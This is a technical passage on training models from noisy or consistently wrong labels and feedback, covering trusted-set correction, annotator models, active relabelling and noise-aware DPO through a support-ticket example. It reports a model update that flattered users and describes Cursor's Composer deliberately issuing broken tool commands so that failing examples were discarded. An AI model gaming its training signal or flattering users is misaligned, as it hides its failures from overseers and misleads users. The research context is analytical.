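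OpenAI's pre-release tests had a similar weakness. The company gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested they liked it. Those users probably shared the preference that had influenced the training, so their approval could not reveal the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time.

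### Code suggestions that users accept or reject

Programmers who accept or reject a suggested edit give a more concrete signal. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from September 2025, describe how the code editor Cursor trains its suggestion model this way. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

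0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. Cursor then releases the updated model and collects new data from it, which takes between an hour and a half and two hours per round.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28% relative to the previous rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. The acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the accepted code was correct, and many programmers could miss the same subtle bug.

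Cursor uses a similar loop for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release a new version every five hours. They call the training signal noisy and say they need large batches to see progress. Large batches help with random errors, such as a programmer rejecting a good edit after changing their mind about the task. In a comparison among real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

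Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor selected its training data. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid tool command. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to issue a broken command deliberately, because the example was then discarded and the model received no penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. When a model is trained in a continual loop, its behaviour partly determines which samples the filter removes, so training can teach it to fail in ways that get the examples discarded. Filtering a fixed dataset does not carry this risk, because the filter cannot affect which samples people collect.

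## Information that can expose consistent errors

The two companies in the earlier example had identical tickets and staff labels, but refund disputes belonged in a different queue at each. A method can distinguish the companies only by using information that differs between them. Labels from someone who knows each company's rule would differ, and records of what happened to the tickets afterwards might too.

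### Estimating error rates from verified labels

The most direct source is a trusted set, a small set of items whose labels someone has verified independently of the stream. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use one to estimate the noise transition matrix T. Their method, gold loss correction, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the observed labels, so that it learns which label people would give each item.
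2. Run this network on the verified items. For each true class i, average the probability it gives to class j. This average is the estimate of T_ij.
3. Train a new network on all the data, using loss correction with the estimated T for the unverified labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the verified ones.

In symbols, if A_i is the set of verified items of class i, step 2 computes

T̂_ij = (1/|A_i|) · Σ_{x in A_i} p̂(ỹ = j | x).

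This assumes that, given the item, the true class has no further influence on the observed label, which holds if each item has only one possible true class. Averaging probabilities works better than counting the network's top predictions. If staff send a random 30% of billing tickets to the technical queue, the top prediction for every billing ticket is still "billing", so counting them would give an error rate of zero.

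Suppose a supervisor verifies 20 billing tickets, one of which is a refund dispute. The careful staff from the earlier example misfile about 5.3% of ordinary billing tickets and all refund disputes as technical, so the network assigns "technical" a probability of 0.053 on each of the 19 ordinary tickets and 1 on the refund dispute. The average is (19 × 0.053 + 1)/20 = 0.10, the true error rate for billing tickets. Twenty verified tickets were enough here because the network had already learned the staff's habits from 2,000 unverified ones.

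The table shows test error when 5% of the training data is verified. The figures in the first four rows are rough averages over eleven noise levels from 0% to 100%.

| Data and errors | All labels, no correction | Verified labels only | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each class mislabelled as one other class | 53.3% | 39.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, errors spread evenly | 31.9% | 39.6% | 9.0% |
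| Film-review sentences, positive and negative swapped | 50.2% | 45.4% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-100, errors among similar classes | 50.9% | 82.4% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, labels from a weak classifier | 27.1% | 39.6% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, labels from a weak classifier | 71.1% | 82.4% | 68.7% |

The first row includes noise levels at which most or all of the images in a class have the same wrong label. No method could detect that from the observed labels alone, but the verified images show which class people have mislabeled. The gain is much smaller in the last two rows, where the errors depended on the individual image and no single table could describe them. Correction also had less to fix on CIFAR-10, because a network trained without it was right 73% of the time even though only 40% of its training labels were correct.

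Refund disputes are harder because the error affects only part of a class. The estimated table is accurate, but it applies the same 10% error rate to every billing ticket. On a refund dispute labelled "technical", the corrected loss is −log(0.10 · p_b + 0.98 · p_t), where p_b and p_t are the new network's probabilities for the billing and technical queues. This loss is lowest when p_t is 1, so the network still learns the wrong queue.

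The verified labels counteract the staff's errors, but there are few of them. If two of the 50 disputes have verified labels and the other 48 have the staff's labels, the total loss is lowest when the network gives "billing" a probability of 4.5%. The supervisor would have to verify 23 of the 50 to raise that probability above one half.

A separate table for refund disputes would solve this. Its billing row would be 0 and 1, because staff label every such ticket "technical". The staff's labels would then have almost no effect on training, and two verified labels would be enough to decide the queue. The closed-loop correction described earlier can make a similar distinction, because its correcting network takes the item's features as input as well as its label. Both approaches require someone to find the refund disputes first.

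### How large an audit has to be

If refund disputes make up 2% of tickets, a random audit of 100 tickets will contain two of them on average, but has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none.

One misfiled dispute looks like an ordinary slip. If staff misfiled disputes no more often than other billing tickets, the chance that two verified disputes were both misfiled would be 0.28%, and the chance that three were would be 0.015%. But the company doesn't know in advance which kind of ticket to suspect. If it checks two billing tickets of each of 50 kinds, there is about a 13% chance that both tickets of at least one kind will be misfiled through slips alone. If it checks three of each, the chance that all three of any kind will be misfiled this way is below 1%, so three misfiled disputes are reasonable evidence of a consistent error.

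| Refund disputes needed | Random tickets to audit for a 95% chance of finding that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 149 |
| 2 | 236 |
| 3 | 313 |

At three minutes a ticket, checking the sample in the last row takes about 16 hours. Stratified sampling, which draws a fixed number of tickets from each group, takes less time. If software sorts the tickets into 50 groups of similar texts, drawing three from each group gives 150 tickets. These include three refund disputes if the disputes form their own group, which is plausible because the network that Bai and colleagues trained on mislabelled whales still learned to recognise whales as a distinct kind of animal.

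The auditor has to know the company's rules and should label each ticket without seeing the existing label, because reviewers in the greenhouse-gas experiment accepted most of the suggested answers that broke the labelling rules.

### Weighting the stream towards a trusted set

A trusted set can also determine how much each unverified label should count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, do this for reward models. They give each training example a weight w_i, initially 1, and train the model on the weighted loss. They then calculate how the trained model's loss on a trusted target set would change if each weight were slightly larger, and update the weights:

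w_i ← max(0, w_i − η · ∂L_target/∂w_i).

The method gives less weight to examples that raise the target loss and more weight to those that lower it. Updating the weights requires differentiating through the training process, which takes a lot of computation. The method reduces the computation by updating the weights after each segment of a training run, and by learning them with a small model before using them to train larger ones.

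They also tested a version suited to streams, which uses a simple function to calculate each weight from a numerical representation of the text. Once fitted, the function can weight new examples without repeating the procedure. A function fitted with a half-billion-parameter model on a subset of the data improved models of up to seven billion parameters on a dataset that had mostly not been used to fit it.

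The training data were about 155,000 human preferences from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The target set had 6,796 pairs of answers to science, mathematics and coding questions, which qualified people or answer-checking programs had labelled. Learned weights reduced the loss on separate test pairs to 0.5572, from 0.6631 with equal weights, which was not much better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. Part of this improvement probably came from favouring technical questions rather than from removing wrong labels. In another test, weighting usually restored the performance lost to bot-generated labels.

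Reserving some trusted pairs to set the weights worked better than training on all of them. For every size of trusted set tested, the best split used 250 pairs to set the weights and the rest as training data.

Driss and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear problem, that weighting can overcome biased labels. The labels in this problem are correct for half of the possible inputs and shifted for the other half. Choosing examples by their effect on a small target set drives the error to zero as the data grow, while training on everything and then fine-tuning on the target set does not. The proof works because the same simple rule gives the correct labels for both halves, so the model can learn it from the clean half alone.

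Weighting could favour the one in ten lockout tickets that are labelled correctly, if the weight depends on the label as well as the text. Refund disputes have no correct labels, so weighting can only remove the wrong ones and leave the model to generalise from other billing tickets. Even that requires some disputes in the target set.

### Several people labelling the same ticket

A company might hope to find its mistakes by comparing staff with one another. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate how often observers make errors in patient records when the true answer is unavailable. Each person a has their own error table T⁽ᵃ⁾, and π_k is the share of items that belong to class k. Given everyone's labels for an item, the probability that its true class is k is proportional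 to

π_k · Π_a T⁽ᵃ⁾_{k,ỹ_a},

where ỹ_a is the label from person a. The method starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each person's table from it. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label, and repeats both steps until the figures settle.

Suppose one staff member is right 95% of the time and two others only 60% of the time, and the queues are equally common. If the first chooses "billing" and the others choose "technical", a majority vote gives "technical". The model compares 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for "billing" with 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for "technical", and gives "billing" a probability of 89%.

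*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates this advantage. With three labels per item and errors that depended on the true class, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, while majority voting recovered 79.4%. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for three observers, which the identifiability theorem also requires. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two labelers, both language models, and set the starting estimates from 400 human-verified labels.

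Multiplying the probabilities assumes that people's errors are independent once the true class is fixed. Refund disputes violate this assumption. Suppose three people label all 2,000 tickets from the earlier example: two ordinary staff members and a specialist who knows every rule. On the 50 refund disputes, the ordinary staff both choose "technical" and the specialist chooses "billing". Independent errors would rarely coincide, so the model assigns a higher probability to the specialist being wrong. It counts the disputes as technical tickets and estimates that the specialist mislabels about 5% of technical tickets, although the specialist has made no mistakes. When the ordinary staff both disagree with the specialist, the model gives their answer a probability of about 95%. Adding more ordinary staff would raise this probability further.

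In *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, Torrance (1994) studied the same problem in medicine, where two tests with similar components can fail on the same patients.

The company can avoid the problem by measuring the specialist's error rates separately. If the specialist labels technical tickets "billing" at rate a and billing tickets "billing" at rate b, and labels a share q of some kind of ticket "billing", then the true billing share of those tickets is (q − a)/(b − a). *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that this calculation does not require annotators to be independent, but it may fail if the error rates vary among items of the same class.

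The specialist's rates hardly vary, so the formula works. For ordinary staff on refund disputes, it gives (0 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about −2%. A negative share is impossible, which suggests that the usual rates don't apply. But this is weak evidence with only 50 tickets. If all 50 were truly technical, staff working at those rates would still have a 36% chance of labeling none of them "billing".

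### Choosing which labels to recheck

Verifying labels takes a lot of work, so many systems use active label correction, which tries to select the labels most likely to be wrong for checking. In an early version, *CorrActive Learning* by Nallapati, Surdeanu and Manning, a classifier trains on the noisy labels, and a person reviews the examples whose observed labels it assigns the lowest probability. The person corrects any mistakes, the classifier retrains, and the cycle repeats.

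Nallapati and colleagues tried the system on 7,042 entries from court dockets. A legal expert reviewed about 160 of them and changed about 100 labels, and the classifier's score rose steadily. In a simulation with about 5,000 training examples, 20% of them randomly mislabelled, the system showed about 820 examples before it stopped, and roughly 80% of those were mislabelled. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 164 wrong labels. At the start, however, random sampling improved the classifier faster. Nallapati and colleagues suggest that the most obvious errors are far from the boundary between the classes and so reveal little about where it lies.

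Other methods choose the items on which the classifier is least certain, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. In *Active Label Correction Using Robust Parameter Update and Entropy Propagation*, Kim points out that such items tend to be near one another, so labelling a batch of them is wasteful. After each query, Kim's method sets that item's entropy to zero and lowers the entropy of its neighbours, which moves the next query elsewhere. It also reduces the influence of samples whose loss stays high during training. On average, 97.9% of the items it chose were mislabelled, compared with about 91.1% for an existing loss-based method.

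Neither criterion flags refund disputes, because their loss and entropy are zero under the ideal network. In the earlier example of 2,000 tickets, an audit of the 70 with the highest loss would find all 70 scattered slips and no refund disputes. A random audit of 70 would find only about two slips but would have an 83% chance of including at least one dispute. A company that wants to find both kinds of error needs to spend part of its budget on random or stratified checks, even though most of those checks will find no errors.

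On lockout tickets, the few correct "billing" labels have a high loss, so the system sends them for review. A reviewer who knows the rule will confirm them. Nallapati and colleagues' algorithm would then continue as before because no label has changed, but the company should treat the confirmation as a warning. When the network assigns a very low probability to a correct label, the labels on similar tickets are probably wrong.

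### Language models as second annotators

A language model can recheck far more labels than a specialist can. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a GPT-3.5 label at under $0.003, about a twentieth of the cost of a crowd worker's label. Its system, NoiseAL, trains two small networks on the noisy labels. When both networks have learned a label but its loss still looks suspicious, NoiseAL prompts GPT-3.5 for a new one, using five similar examples whose labels appear correct.

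On a set of questions sorted by type, GPT-3.5 alone was right 61.6% of the time. When 20% of the original labels were wrong, its labels for the suspicious questions, produced with the examples, were 64% correct in the third epoch and 99% correct in the sixth. When 40% of the labels were wrong in a class-dependent pattern, NoiseAL reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the best method without a language model. On film reviews with 40% instance-dependent noise, NoiseAL reached 90.2% but GPT-3.5 alone reached 90.8%, so the noisy labels added nothing there.

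NoiseAL would probably not send the refund disputes to the language model, because their loss is low. If it did, the five similar examples would be other refund disputes labelled "technical", and the language model would learn the staff's mistake from them.

Asking a model about every ticket without examples avoids both problems, but the model then relies on general knowledge. It would probably put refund disputes under billing, which is right at the first company and wrong at the second. It would probably put "I'm locked out" under technical, as most staff do, because the text doesn't mention a failed payment. The company's written rules would help the model with the disputes, but for the lockouts it would also need the customer's payment record.

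Using several models adds less information than using the same number of models with independent errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, combined yes-or-no judgements from six models, including two from Anthropic and two from Meta. One method weighted the votes as if the models' errors were independent. Another also estimated, for each true class, how strongly each pair of models tended to vote together.

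| Task | Weighted vote, errors assumed independent | With estimated dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 82% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 72% | 79% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 61% | 68% |

They also construct a case in which every judge is right more often than not, but for one class the judges sometimes all give the wrong answer together. A voting method that assumes the judges are independent then gets a fixed share of the items wrong, no matter how many judges vote.

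These results concern errors that models share with one another. It is less clear whether models share people's errors. Driss and colleagues added 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones. The mixture did no better than the human labels alone when all labels had equal weight, but it did best when the weights were learned. This suggests that the model's labels contained useful information, but they covered different pairs of answers from the human labels, so the benefit may have come from having more data. A direct test would have people and a model label the same verified items and count how often both make the same mistake. A company could do this with its audited tickets, and should check each kind of ticket separately, because a model whose errors are independent of staff errors on most tickets may still share their mistake on lockouts.

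### Modelling which labels people get wrong

Another approach adds an assumption about how people make errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Let p be the probability the model gives to the recorded preference and ε the probability that someone flipped this particular pair. The loss is

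−log[(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)].

This is loss correction with two classes and a different error rate, ε, for each item. A second, very simple model estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their wording is, and how the language model scores them. After a warm-up, training alternates between the two models.

The estimate of ε changes how strongly each pair affects training. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.1, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.90. The new loss lowers this to 0.40 if ε is 0.1 and to 0.04 if ε is 0.4. If ε is 0.6, the weight becomes −0.03, so the pair trains the model slightly towards the opposite preference.

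Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the error model is accurate, and that the error model converges to the right values if the language model is accurate. Neither result shows that both will become accurate together. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the loss unchanged, which is the same ambiguity as between staff who are wrong 30% of the time and staff who are wrong 70% of the time. The method therefore has to rely on the error model being simple and the language model having learned mostly right preferences during the warm-up.

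This worked very well in the experiments. The table shows how often each model correctly ranked clean test pairs from UltraFeedback after training on data in which some pairs were flipped.

| Model | Pairs flipped | Ordinary DPO | Best competing method | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
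| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The researchers simulated consistent errors by scoring each pair with a randomly chosen formula and flipping it whenever the score passed a threshold, so the same kind of pair was always wrong. The test was favourable to the error model because the formula had the same simple form and used the same kinds of features, although the error model was given only the lengths. If long responses confuse people, an error model based on length can learn this, but the length of a refund dispute doesn't explain why staff misfile it. Someone would have to suspect the cause and give the model a suitable feature, and would still need verified labels to check which explanation was right.

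### What happens to the ticket later

Later events can reveal errors without an audit. If staff send a refund dispute to the technical team and that team transfers it to billing, the transfer is evidence that the first label was wrong. A reopened ticket is weaker evidence, because the answer may have been poor even though the queue was right. For a shopping assistant, a returned product may mean that the recommendation was wrong, or that the customer ordered the wrong size or changed their mind.

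An outcome does not have to be reliable to expose a consistent error. Suppose the technical team transfers 30% of refund disputes to billing and 3% of genuine technical tickets. It would transfer about 15 of the 50 disputes, compared with one or two of 50 genuine technical tickets. The company could easily see the difference by counting transfers for each kind of ticket.

For a single ticket, a transfer is much stronger evidence of the correct queue than the lack of one. If a ticket is equally likely to belong to either queue, a transfer to billing raises the probability that it belongs there to 91%, while the lack of a transfer lowers it only to 42%. A system that treated every untransferred ticket as correctly labelled would accept most of the staff's mistakes.

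The evidence also depends on who can notice the error. The technical team can expose the mistake only if it knows refunds are not its job. If it handles the disputes itself, they never come back. Customers may not notice either, like the airline customers in Kongsilp's experiment. Some who do notice will give up without reopening the ticket. If certain groups of customers complain less than others, errors that affect them will stay hidden longer.

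Outcomes also take time to arrive, like the delayed malware labels. A shop with a 30-day return period cannot count a purchase as kept until that period ends. The company's rules can change during the wait, so each record needs the date of the original label and the rule that applied then.

The label determines which outcome the company can observe. If staff send every refund dispute to the technical team, nobody finds out how the billing team would have handled one. Sending a few randomly chosen disputes to billing would reveal this, but it would misroute some tickets if the staff were right.
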